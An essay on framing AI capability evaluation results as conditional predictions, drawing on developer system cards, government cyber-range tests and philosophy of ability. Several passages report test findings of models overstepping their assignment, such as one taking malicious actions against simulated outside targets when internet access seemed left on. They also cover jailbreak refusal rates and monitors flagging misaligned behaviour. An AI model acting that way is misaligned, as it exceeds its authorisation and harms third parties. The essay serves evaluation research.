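# Stating AI capability evaluation results as conditional predictions about deployment

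## What an evaluation result is and how reports state it now

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside testers and government institutes run their own. The results go into published reports, which customers and regulators read when they decide whether to use or permit the model. A report usually gives a score or a finding about whether the model has reached some level of danger. It could instead make a conditional prediction, which states how probable an event is if people use the model in a certain way, but this is less common.

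### From a test to a score

Most of the models evaluated are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and that developers then train further to answer questions and operate software. To evaluate one, testers need a set of tasks, a way of getting the model to perform well on them, a rule for marking its answers and a formula that turns the marks into a score. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, add that testers should say exactly which system they tested, including the version and any extra training. They should also describe its operating context, meaning the tools it had, its settings, how much computing it could use, and whether testers reached it directly or through a chat assistant. The same model can score differently when any of these changes.

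Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean the work of getting a model to perform at its best. It includes the prompts, the tools, the computing budget and sometimes further training.

The marking rule can matter just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on laboratory knowledge needed to make a biological weapon (a system card describes a developer's testing of a new model). Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning line of 80%, which is based on experts' answers. But OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions of this sort, and Astra refused many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal or evasive answer as a success, the score rose to 90%.

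The 63% reflects both capability and propensity, while the 90% is a deliberately generous figure for capability alone. A capability is what a system would succeed at if it tried, though philosophers have contested this wording as an account of ability in general. A propensity is how likely the system is to attempt or produce a behaviour in given circumstances. A model that could explain how to grow a virus but refuses to has the capability and, in those circumstances, little propensity to use it.

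Both matter for deployment, which means any use of a model outside testing, by the public, by customers or by staff inside the developer's own company. Putting numbers on deployment takes conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another holds. Suppose a commuter keeps notes for 200 working days. It rains on 50 of them, and the bus is late on 20 of those 50. On the 150 dry days it is late 15 times. The probability of a late bus given rain is then

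$$P(\text{late} \mid \text{rain}) = \frac{P(\text{late and rain})}{P(\text{rain})} = \frac{20/200}{50/200} = 40\%,$$

while on a dry day it is 10%, and over all days 17.5%. Someone who knows only the 17.5% will plan badly for a wet morning.

A conditional prediction about a model gives the probability of an outcome, given a named system, its circumstances and what people do with it. An invented example is that if a hospital lets this version of the model reorder supplies with no human check, there is a 2% chance of at least one unauthorised order in the first month.

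### What a report can claim

The safest claim a report can make is that the model did something at least once. If the model found a certain class of security flaw during testing, it can find that class of flaw, even if it later fails to. Evaluators call such a result a lower bound because the model may be capable of more. The claim is the same whether the model succeeded once in a thousand tries or every time, so it doesn't indicate how often the model succeeds.

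Threshold claims place the model above or below a level the developer set in advance, usually because crossing it calls for stronger safeguards. Rate claims give the frequency of a behaviour under a particular kind of use, such as the number of cases in a thousand in which the model will do it.

Of these, only a rate claim about future use is a prediction, which an observer can check by counting what happens in deployment. A lower bound records something that has already happened. A threshold claim assigns the model to a class, and that assignment is right or wrong even if nobody ever uses the model again.

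Scores are easy to mistake for rates of this kind because they are often percentages. Anthropic's launch post *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts to cut the loading times of every page of a web app. This is a success rate over repeated attempts at one job. A customer with a different app learns that the model can do such work, but cannot tell from these attempts whether it will succeed on their app at the same rate.

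### From the test set to real tasks

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain why in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. They grant that a score supports a statistical claim. If a model correctly answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set, testers can expect about the same on other questions from that set. A score of 60 on 100 questions drawn at random from a much larger bank puts the rate for the whole bank between roughly 50% and 70%.

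But real tasks don't come from the question bank. To apply the 60% to an actual intrusion, or to a company's security work, one has to assume that the test questions represent those tasks well, and the score provides no evidence for that assumption. Barnett and Thiergart worry mostly that models will show more capability in real use than they did in the test, because the test tasks were too narrow or because users will try approaches that the testers never thought of.

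An evaluation can also overstate how often a model will fail in deployment. OpenAI built several of its safety tests for Astra from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. A model that fails on a tenth of these cases may fail on a much smaller share of ordinary ones.

The rate at which a model oversteps its assignment can depend heavily on the circumstances of the test. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra worked on extremely hard hacking exercises with an easier target, outside the assignment, placed nearby as bait. It never attacked the bait. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then put Astra into simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, about 12%. When the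 instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500. Each figure is a sound record of its own test, but none is Astra's general rate of overstepping, because such a rate exists only for a given set of circumstances. OpenAI likewise does not take its own result of zero as proof that the model would respect every boundary in real settings.

A prediction needs an extra premise about how the test resembles the use, and the argument so far leaves open whether that premise can be supplied. Barnett and Thiergart take a harder line on claims that a model *cannot* do something. They give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw in one published benchmark. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% on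 a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. The first result depended on the testers' skill as much as the model's. Since there is no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete, they conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on capability.

Failing to elicit a capability doesn't prove that the model lacks it, but a long and well-funded failure is still some evidence. Barnett and Thiergart deny only that it is strong evidence by itself. They also accept that, for deliberate misuse, evaluators don't need to find the model's true limit. Evaluators only need to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, which Barnett and Thiergart think is possible in principle but not yet the case.

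### OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra

Astra's cyber rating went through two wordings in under four weeks. The first appeared in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on August 7, 2026, while the model was still in development. Based on early test results and expert assessments, the company concluded that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

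"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence, and someone could honestly say it whether they thought the model was 5% or 90% likely to be Critical. The phrase therefore gives readers little information about the model. That does no harm when the phrase is used to trigger precautions, and OpenAI did pause internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls.

The designation followed on September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model's training data included some of those flaws, so the company assembled a new set of 20 recently disclosed ones. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led sessions, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and chained several operating system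 flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

This is lower-bound evidence, and it suits a positive threshold finding well, because a claim that the model "can" do something requires successes. The finding still involves judgement, since the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the examples in *Path to Astra* come from a JavaScript engine, a browser and an operating system. OpenAI also notes that its results on the fresh set reflect a restricted form of access for defensive security work. Ordinary customers get a configuration with tighter limits.

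The method supports negative findings less well. OpenAI concluded that Astra need not count as Critical in biology because it passed none of the four tests now in use for that level. The same system card describes evaluations as a lower bound on potential capabilities, and more prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal capabilities above that bound. These statements are consistent if the finding means that Astra has not been shown to be Critical, but the tests do not show that it is unable to reach that level.

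### Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, follows the same pattern with different thresholds. The company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to new ones. It bases the CB-2 finding on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept it below CB-2. This is a better argument than a low score alone because it identifies specific weaknesses, though it still depends on nobody finding a way around them.

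On AI research, Anthropic found that the model was far from able to replace its scientists and engineers, and that internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. On hacking, it saw "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. This phrase puts the burden of proof on showing that a capability exists, while OpenAI's "cannot rule out" puts it on showing that the capability is absent. Both phrases could be true of the same model if the tests had neither shown the capability nor excluded it.

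The card comes closest to giving a probability when it discusses misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of ends that its developers did not intend. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and cites its *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasons. That report is dated August, the month before Opus 5.5 came out, and breaks the rating into a chain of claims. Models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities; severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour and has gone unnoticed is "very unlikely"; catastrophic harm from several other sources is "likely to be mitigated". The claims also distinguish between circumstances of use, since Anthropic considers such harm less likely to come from outside customers' use than from use inside the company.

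This is much closer to a conditional prediction than a threshold finding is, because it concerns an event in the world and separates some of the conditions under which the event might occur. But the words only rank the claims by likelihood and don't give probabilities. One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean one chance in fifty and another one in ten thousand, and a decision about a catastrophe would depend mostly on that difference. And unless the catastrophe happened, nobody could later find that "low" had been wrong.

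### What the reader still has to guess

Suppose a bank is considering letting Astra work on its software. It would like to know how often, per task, the model will do something the bank has not authorised. OpenAI publishes a similar figure. It reran 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding tool, with Astra in a simulated setting, and an automated monitor flagged 34 of them, or 0.063%, for seriously misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI offers this mainly as a signal about risk inside the company, because outside use differs from its own. The bank has to guess how much its permissions, code and staff would change the figure.

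A regulator has a harder question, such as how likely it is that someone will use Astra to break into a hospital network within a year. The Critical designation means that the model has the skill for such attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get around a model's refusals. To estimate the chance of a break-in from that figure, the regulator would also need to know how many people will try, how many attempts each will make before the company shuts the account, how much the other filters catch, and how often the help that gets through is enough to complete a break-in. OpenAI gives none of these numbers alongside the 91.5%.

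## The parts of a conditional prediction

The bank and the regulator had to guess because the published figures left out most of what their questions depended on. A conditional prediction includes those details. Its general form is

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{system},\ \text{circumstances},\ \text{action}) = p.$$

Everything to the right of the bar is the condition, the part that follows "if" when the prediction is written as a sentence. The circumstances include who is using the system and for what purpose. The outcome needs a time period or a number of uses, because most events become more likely the longer one waits. Whoever makes the prediction should indicate how uncertain *p* is and say beforehand what observation would count against the prediction.

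A test result from April 2026 shows how much a report has to add to turn a result into a conditional prediction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

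### System, user and action

The product name "Claude Mythos Preview" has referred to more than one system. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI's May results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model). It finished one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The April version had never finished Cooling Tower. Luck may account for part of the gap between versions, since ten attempts is a small number. But if someone had made a prediction in April about "Mythos Preview" without naming the checkpoint, it would have been unclear a month later which result to check it against.

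The system also includes the software around the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the range's original evaluation, in which a standard agent program let the model alternate between reasoning and using security tools. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and the model was still improving when it reached that limit. A prediction that leaves out the token budget may hold for a user with little money but fail for one who can pay for more tokens. Filters also matter, because a success rate from Astra's configuration for security work could badly mislead an ordinary customer, whose version has tighter restrictions.

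AISI's testers explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network, so the 3 in 10 result applies to a user who wants the attack to succeed and knows how to set up the model. If a report doesn't describe the user, readers may take the figure as the rate at which the model attacks networks of its own accord, which this test did not measure. Canada's innovation department, ISED, asks for this information in its guidance to evaluators, *What information should AI evaluators share?* The guidance separates tests that represent a typical user from those that represent a specialist or a criminal, and a single try from hundreds of rephrasings of the same request.

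The action is what the prediction supposes someone does. A prediction is an action-relative conditional when its "if" clause names something an agent could do, such as trying a task or releasing a model. The choice of agent and action can greatly change how likely the outcome is. In the regulator's hospital case, a break-in could be likely if a competent attacker aims the model at the network, but unlikely within a year of the model's release if few attackers choose that hospital.

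A predicted probability that doesn't specify an action, such as widening access, combines the model's ability with how many people can use it. A low probability that Mythos Preview will be behind a hospital break-in this year might mean either that the model is bad at break-ins or that hardly anyone can use it, since Anthropic has described it as too powerful for general release. Someone deciding whether to widen access needs the probability given wider access, because the overall probability might be low only because access is narrow.

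### Outcome, period and probability

An outcome has to be an event that an observer can recognise when it happens. Even "finished the range" is somewhat unclear, because AISI describes The Last Ones as ending in full takeover of the network, while *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* gives the objective as getting sensitive data out of a protected database. The two may be equivalent on this range, but on a real network an intruder could take the data without ever controlling the rest.

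The predictor has to pick the event the reader cares about. The average of 22 steps measures partial progress. It is 69% of the 32 steps, and a reader who mistook that for the success rate would more than double the true 30%. But partial progress might matter more to the owner of a real network, since an intruder can do serious damage long before the last step.

Then there is the number of uses. If each use has probability *p* of producing the outcome, and the uses are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in *n* uses is

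$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model has a 1% chance of placing an unauthorised order on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one such order over 100 uses is 63%. So "a 1% chance of an unauthorised order" could describe a tolerable system or an intolerable one, depending on whether the 1% is per use or per year. Readers can't always convert one to the other, because the uses may not be independent. For example, if a model is attacking a network that has no flaw it can find, the hundredth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. It is safer for the predictor to state the probability for the whole period.

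The prediction should also include how uncertain the probability is. A 30% success rate could come from 3 successes in 10 or from 300 in 1,000, and the larger test estimates the underlying rate far more precisely. ISED asks for confidence intervals on almost all evaluations, and explains an interval as the spread of scores to expect if testers repeated the evaluation with a different set of similar questions. The interval doesn't cover the uncertainty in moving to a dissimilar task. An interval around AISI's result would allow for luck between attempts on the range but not for the difference between the range and a company's network, so a prediction about the company has to add that uncertainty separately.

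Finally, the predictor should say what would show the prediction wrong. A single event rarely does, since even an outcome with a 5% chance sometimes happens. A workable approach is to set in advance how many cases to observe and the count at which the prediction has failed. Otherwise, the predictor can always dismiss a bad result as bad luck.

### From the range to a defended network

With these fields filled in, AISI's result becomes a prediction about further attempts on the same range:

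> If AISI runs the April checkpoint of Mythos Preview ten more times on The Last Ones, with the same software, instructions and access, and up to 100 million tokens per attempt, each attempt has a ___ chance of completing all 32 steps.

This is about as easy as prediction gets, because nothing changes between the test and the cases it predicts. A company that wants to know about its own network needs something like this instead:

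> If a skilled attacker who already has access to this company's network directs a stated version of Mythos Preview against it in up to ten attempts over 30 days, while the company's security staff and monitoring work as usual, there is a ___ chance that the model copies the customer database.

Both blanks stay empty for now. The two predictions differ in every field:

| Field | Ten more attempts on the range | A defended company network |
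|---|---|---|
| System | April checkpoint with AISI's software, tools and token budget | Whatever version, tools and budget the attacker has, behind any filters Anthropic applies |
| User and purpose | Government testers measuring capability | An attacker who wants the data |
| Surroundings | A simulated network with no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts | A live network with staff, monitoring and a response to alerts |
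| Action | Testers start the model and tell it to attack | An attacker who is already inside starts the model and tells it to attack |
| Outcome | The model completes all 32 steps | The model copies the customer database |
| Period or number of uses | Ten attempts | Up to ten attempts over 30 days |
| Uncertainty | Luck from one attempt to the next | The same, plus every difference between the range and the company |
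| Evidence against it | A number of completions outside limits that AISI set beforehand | A count of successes, outside limits set beforehand, in staged attacks on comparable networks |

AISI itself names the most important of these differences. The range has no active defenders and none of the defensive software that companies often run, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. On a live network, an alarm might lead staff to disconnect a machine or cancel a password, which could make the later steps of an attack impossible. The range also begins after the attacker has gained access to the network, so the second prediction has to assume that access. A company that wants to know the chance of a break-in from the outside would also need an estimate of how often attackers gain access.

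AISI's conclusion stays within these limits. It says the model can at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone has gained access, but that it cannot be sure about well-defended ones. The May results did not resolve this uncertainty. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI as saying that its evidence does not show how these capabilities will perform against defended enterprise systems. AISI's later account of its ranges still lists the same missing defences.

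The probability for the company could be higher or lower than 30%. Everything AISI lists makes the range easier than real life, which points to a lower probability, but differences in some of the other fields could raise it. A real attacker might have a newer checkpoint, a bigger budget or human experts to help when the model gets stuck. For a company with good security, the missing defences seem likely to matter most.

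"Defended" is also too vague to serve as a condition. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra's Critical rating means it can find and exploit new flaws "across many well-protected systems". The security firm Irregular also tested Astra, and its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both can be true, because a system can be well protected without being fully hardened, but a company still has to work out which description fits its own network. A prediction would be more useful if it specified the defences, including which monitoring software is running and whether anyone watches it at night.

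### Reynolds's projectibility declaration

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) contains the published proposal closest to this form. Reynolds asks evaluators to complete a "projectibility declaration" before they open the final test data. He uses "projectibility" to mean whether results on observed cases justify a particular claim about unobserved ones.

The declaration has thirteen fields. Five largely match the general form: the object under test, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Reynolds requires the population to be stated as a rule that decides whether a given case counts. "Legal tasks" fails this requirement because two studies can both use the label and share no cases. Two more fields record what the evaluators observed and what they claim will follow from it. Another four cover differences that might defeat the claim, the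 evidence that would test those differences, the rule for deciding whether the claim has passed, and the events that would reopen it, such as a new model version. The last two describe how the claim connects to related claims, which matters when an argument relies on several studies.

His worked example is a law firm in Ontario that wants an AI system to draft research memos on employment law. The firm predicts that fewer than 3% of final memos will have a substantive defect, which replaces the vague claim that legal capability "transfers to practice". The prediction applies when the firm uses a fixed version of the application, a lawyer reviews the memos under a written procedure, and the requests are about whether a termination clause is enforceable. A memo is defective if a citation can't be traced to a source, if a cited passage doesn't support the point attached to it, or if the memo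 omits an authority that two lawyers listed as necessary before seeing the memo.

Reynolds then makes up results for 200 requests of this kind to show how the rule works. The claim passes only if the data put the defect rate below 3% with 95% confidence and no dead citation survives review. It fails if the data put the rate above 3% with the same confidence, or if any dead citation survives. Otherwise it is unresolved. With 1 defective memo in 200, the upper limit on the rate is 2.35% and the claim passes. When the firm adds irrelevant cases to the search results, 2 memos in 200 are defective, the upper limit rises to 3.11%, and the claim about that condition is unresolved. On requests about how much notice a dismissed worker is owed, 18 memos in 200 are defective and the claim fails.

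The example gives every field a definite value and shows that success on one kind of request is weak evidence of success on another, even within employment law. The firm can also draw its test cases from the work it wants to predict, whereas AISI had no company's records of 200 past attacks by Mythos Preview to draw on. Reynolds acknowledges that he has not checked the method against outcomes in deployment or shown that evaluators who use it make better decisions.

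### Evaluation contracts and reporting cards

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, start from data that companies already collect after release, using self-driving cars as their case. Companies testing these cars in California have had to report how often the automated system disengages, and federal rules require reports of certain crashes. People use these counts to compare manufacturers, although a company whose cars drive more miles or in harder places will have more to report even if its cars are safer.

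Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" to prevent this. The evaluator starts with the claim that a decision depends on, then asks what data would support it. The contract defines the capability, the exposure (the number of miles, users or other opportunities for the event to occur) and the range of conditions the claim covers. It also records how events get into the data, who has access to the data and who chose the comparison.

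That last group adds the need for a record to the general form, because an event is observable in practice only if somebody records it. Lin and colleagues point out that information not collected at the time may be impossible to recover later. The company in the example above could not check its prediction if its logs didn't show whether anyone had copied the database. The contract is designed for comparing systems, though, and doesn't call for a probability of future events. Lin and colleagues describe it as conceptual and leave others to turn it into working procedures.

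Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public tool, described in *Evaluation Cards*, that collects test scores along with what is known about how each was produced. It shows who reported each score and flags missing settings, thin documentation, and conflicts between reports of the same test. Evaluators can leave fields blank, and there is no field for what the score predicts.

The tool shows how often the system field is left blank. Reuel and colleagues examined about 50,000 combinations of a model, a test and a scoring rule, and 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For agents, every entry lacked the evaluation plan and limits. Some of this information may exist in documents the tool did not use. But where several organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, their results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in just over half of cases,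 so the missing details probably matter.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also covers the people and institutions behind an evaluation. An audit card records who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also includes the auditors' assumptions, their reasons for choosing their methods, and the limitations of the results.

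One item on the card bears directly on prediction. It lists the changes that would make the findings out of date, such as heavy retraining or use in a new setting. Staufer and colleagues read 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 and found that none of them stated any such changes. Readers of those reports therefore could not tell whether a finding still applied to the model on sale, though practice may have improved since then. Both kinds of card would give forecasters better material, but an evaluator could complete either one without predicting anything.

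### How many conditions are enough

One objection is that a prediction with this many conditions is useless, because once someone has specified the checkpoint, tools, user, defences and month, it may describe a situation that never occurs. The May results for Mythos Preview show how quickly a named system can go out of date. The paperwork also takes time, and Staufer and colleagues concede that it could be a heavy burden on small organisations, which may have little time to spare for the evaluation itself.

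Adding conditions also leaves less data for estimating each rate. If testers have 1,000 recorded conversations and want a separate rate for every combination of five yes-or-no conditions, they have 32 groups with about 31 conversations in each, too few to learn much about anything rare. Conditions can also protect a prediction from being proved wrong. Reynolds admits that an evaluator can rescue a failing claim by narrowing it until it passes, and a developer whose prediction fails could always point to some condition that the customer didn't quite meet.

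The best reply is that a prediction needs only the conditions that matter to the decision at hand. Leaving a condition out is legitimate, and its effect is to average over the possibilities. If *c* stands for the different values the missing condition could take, then

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) = \sum_c P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}, c)\,P(c \mid \text{action}).$$

The commuter's 17.5% chance of a late bus was an average of this kind. It is the right number for someone deciding whether to take the bus all year, assuming typical weather, but not for someone who can see that it's raining.

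A condition is worth stating if it changes the probability enough to affect the decision, and if the person deciding knows its value, can control it, or expects it to differ from the test. A bank can decide what permissions to give a model, so a prediction for the bank should include them. The prediction probably doesn't need to include a sampling setting that the developer fixes for every customer. Conditions such as the mix of requests from staff can also be left out if the test cases came from a similar mix.

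Existing proposals already allow for this kind of scaling back. ISED wants disclosure to be proportionate to a system's risk and possible impact. Reynolds says a firm that can't afford his full study could check a modest number of old files, run the system alongside ordinary work without relying on it, and log what goes wrong. That evidence would support a narrower use but leave the question of rare failures open.

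This reply works well for the law firm, which has one decision to make and knows its own business. It works less well for a developer whose report has thousands of readers, since the conditions that matter to a bank may be irrelevant to a school. The developer could publish separate predictions for a few common uses, with enough detail for other readers to adapt them. Some of that detail may have to stay private, because ISED advises evaluators to withhold anything that would help an attacker, and that could include parts of the set-up that a defender would want to know.

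Choosing a few conditions also requires knowing which ones matter. Reynolds accepts that evaluators can never determine this from data alone and have to rely on past failures and knowledge of the field. They can at least finalize their list before they see the results, which makes it harder to narrow a claim after it fails. An experienced lawyer can probably name most of the conditions that matter for a legal memo, but evaluators are much more likely to miss one when the task is an attack on a live network.

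## Philosophical accounts of ability as a conditional

Defining a capability as what a system would succeed at if it tried applies an old account of human ability to machines. Most philosophers who work on ability think that account is wrong as it stands. They object by citing ordinary cases, such as a golfer who misses an easy shot. The replacements they propose differ on whether ability is a yes-or-no matter, a matter of degree or a probability.

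### The simple conditional analysis

David Hume wrote in 1748 that liberty is a power to act or not act as the will decides, so that if we choose to stay at rest, we may, and if we choose to move, we also may. In 1912 G. E. Moore turned this into the claim that a person could have acted otherwise if she would have done so had she chosen to. As Jaster recounts in *Agents' Abilities* (2020), both men wanted to show that people can act otherwise even if determinism is true and the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. "She would have stayed if she had chosen to stay" can be true even when the past guaranteed that she would choose to leave.

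Moore's word "choose" caused trouble, because people do some things without choosing to first, and a choice can disrupt a skilled performance. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, describes how philosophers considered "want", "intend" and other verbs before largely settling on "try". The simple conditional analysis is then

$$S \text{ can do } X \iff \text{if } S \text{ tried to do } X,\ S \text{ would do } X.$$

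The main rival to the conditional analysis was the view that a person can do something if her doing it is compatible with her make-up and circumstances. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) argues that this condition is too weak. In its example, Susie, a small child who hardly ever gets a dart to reach the board, says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. Nothing about her body or the room rules out a bullseye, so her claim is plainly true on the rival view, but few people would accept it. The conditional analysis equates her claim with "if she tried, she would hit it", which isn't clearly true.

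Limiting the rival view to normal outcomes doesn't help. Susie can say the sentence "The world is everything that is the case", although saying it would be at least as abnormal for a small child as hitting the bullseye. The difference is that she would say the sentence if she tried.

### The golfer, the red sweet and the lucky dart

Philosophers commonly judge a conditional about what would happen by imagining the situation most like the actual one in which the "if" clause is true, then checking whether the "then" clause is also true there.

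J. L. Austin challenged the simple analysis with the example of a golfer who misses a short putt that he could have holed. In Mandelkern and colleagues' version, a skilled golfer called Jones tries an easy shot onto the green and misses. Since Jones did try, the most similar situation in which he tries is the actual one, where he misses. So it is false that he would have made the shot if he had tried, and the simple analysis implies that he couldn't have made it. Yet it seems true that he could have. People also say things like "he can make this, though he might miss", which would contradict itself if "can" meant "would if he tried".

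In 1968 Keith Lehrer described a case where the conditional is true but the person lacks the ability. Someone offers Larry a bowl of red sweets, but he has a pathological phobia of them and nothing could bring him to take one. It is still true that he would take one if he tried, because in the most similar situation where he tries, he doesn't have the phobia.

Mandelkern and colleagues are not fully convinced that the conditional is true here, since Larry has a phobia. A variant about a man in a coma is harder to dispute. He can't take a walk, but if he tried to, he would have to be conscious, and then he would probably walk.

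The lucky dart is the most contested of these cases. Susie tries to hit the bullseye, throws wildly, and hits it. Most theories of conditionals count a conditional as true when both of its parts are true, so the simple analysis implies that she was able to hit the bullseye. Anthony Kenny objected in 1976 that a hopeless player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to do so. He also said that he never knew how to spell "seize", so he guessed each time and got it right half the time without being able to spell it. Many philosophers share his view that ability requires control. But it sounds absurd to say "Susie might try to hit the bullseye and succeed, but she can't hit it", which suggests that success shows ability.

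Mandelkern and colleagues reject rescuing the simple analysis by choosing the imagined situations differently whenever the claim concerns ability. They argue that without some independent account of this choice, the analysis would lose its connection to what we know about conditionals and would no longer predict or explain anything.

### Trying a different action

Their own proposal, the act conditional analysis, lets the person try something other than the thing she is able to do:

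$$S \text{ can do } X \iff \text{for some practically available action } A,\ \text{if } S \text{ tried } A,\ S \text{ would do } X.$$

This helps with actions that go wrong when people try to do them directly. A healthy man can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and breathe oddly. He would breathe normally if he tried to work on a paper instead.

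The act conditional analysis also gives a better account of what people "cannot but" do. Suppose a lift has two buttons, and John doesn't know that their wires are crossed, so the first-floor button leads to the basement and the basement button leads to the first floor. If he tried to avoid the first floor, he would press the basement button and end up on the first floor. The simple analysis therefore implies that he cannot but go to the first floor and, by the same reasoning, that he cannot but go to the basement. These can't both be true. On the act conditional analysis, John cannot but go somewhere only if he would end up there whichever available action he tried, so both claims are false.

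Roughly, an action is "practically available" if the person could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing X or of avoiding X, which normally requires her to know that it would have that result. Without some such limit, people would count as able to do too much. Suppose Lizzie is in a falling plane with a hundred buttons in front of her. One turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel, but she has no idea which is which. She would save the plane if she tried to press the right button. But if she told the crew "I can turn on the autopilot", they would be right to blame her afterwards for saying so.

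A bystander who knew the answer could still say, "She can do it, she just has to press the seventh button". Mandelkern and colleagues therefore allow two readings. On the subjective reading, what is available depends on what the person knows about her situation. On the objective reading, it depends on all the relevant facts, including those she doesn't know.

On the objective reading, the golfer Jones was able to make the shot he missed. Suppose a freak gust blew his ball off course, and he would have made the shot by aiming to the right of a certain tree. He didn't know the gust was coming, but he knew how to allow for one, so given the full facts, he had an available action that would have worked. A weaker player would probably have missed even if told about the wind, so that player was not able to make the shot.

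This explanation works only if there was something Jones didn't know. Mandelkern and colleagues use the basketball player Stephen Curry as an example of misses that don't involve such ignorance. If Curry misses because he is too tired to carry out the move, they say he wasn't able to make that shot. If he misses because his attention slipped, they say he may never have tried the exact action that would have worked, with a particular arc and spin, and so he was able to make the shot. This second reply may apply too widely, because a great many misses could be described as failures to try exactly the right movement.

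Larry's case looks simpler. Given his phobia, he couldn't reasonably decide to take a red sweet, so the action isn't available to him and he can't do it.

Before Susie throws, no available action would definitely produce a bullseye, so her claim that she can hit it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. If she then gets a lucky hit, she was able to hit the bullseye, because Mandelkern and colleagues almost always treat what a person actually did as available. Kenny would deny that she had this ability. *Abilities and Success* (2019) develops the same kind of analysis and tries to satisfy both sides. It treats "she can hit it" as indeterminate until the result of an attempt is settled, so that success can show ability without making the claim true in advance.

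### Success in enough situations

Jaster gives up the idea that a single imagined attempt settles the question. On her account, a person has an ability to do X if she does X in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. If *t* is the proportion that counts as sufficient, the condition is

$$\frac{\text{relevant situations in which } S \text{ intends } X \text{ and does } X}{\text{relevant situations in which } S \text{ intends } X} \geq t.$$

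The fraction can't be a simple count because there are infinitely many possible situations. Jaster discusses proportions among infinite sets separately, but the idea of a fraction is clear enough for the cases here.

This account handles the golfer better than either conditional analysis does. If Jones makes 95 of every 100 shots like this one, a single miss doesn't show that he lacked the ability, even when it is the shot he actually took. We don't need a gust of wind or a lapse of attention to explain why he could have made it. The account agrees with Kenny about the dart. If Susie hits the bullseye once in a thousand throws, she lacks the ability, even on the throw that goes in.

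Whether Larry counts as able to take the sweet depends on which situations are relevant. If they include ones in which he has no phobia, he takes the sweet nearly every time he intends to, so he counts as able. If he has the phobia in all of them, he never forms the intention, and the proportion is undefined because there are no cases to count. The account therefore also needs to require that he form the intention in at least one relevant situation. Jaster adds this requirement, which she calls existential, in discussing "impeded intentions". With it, the account correctly implies that Larry lacks the ability.

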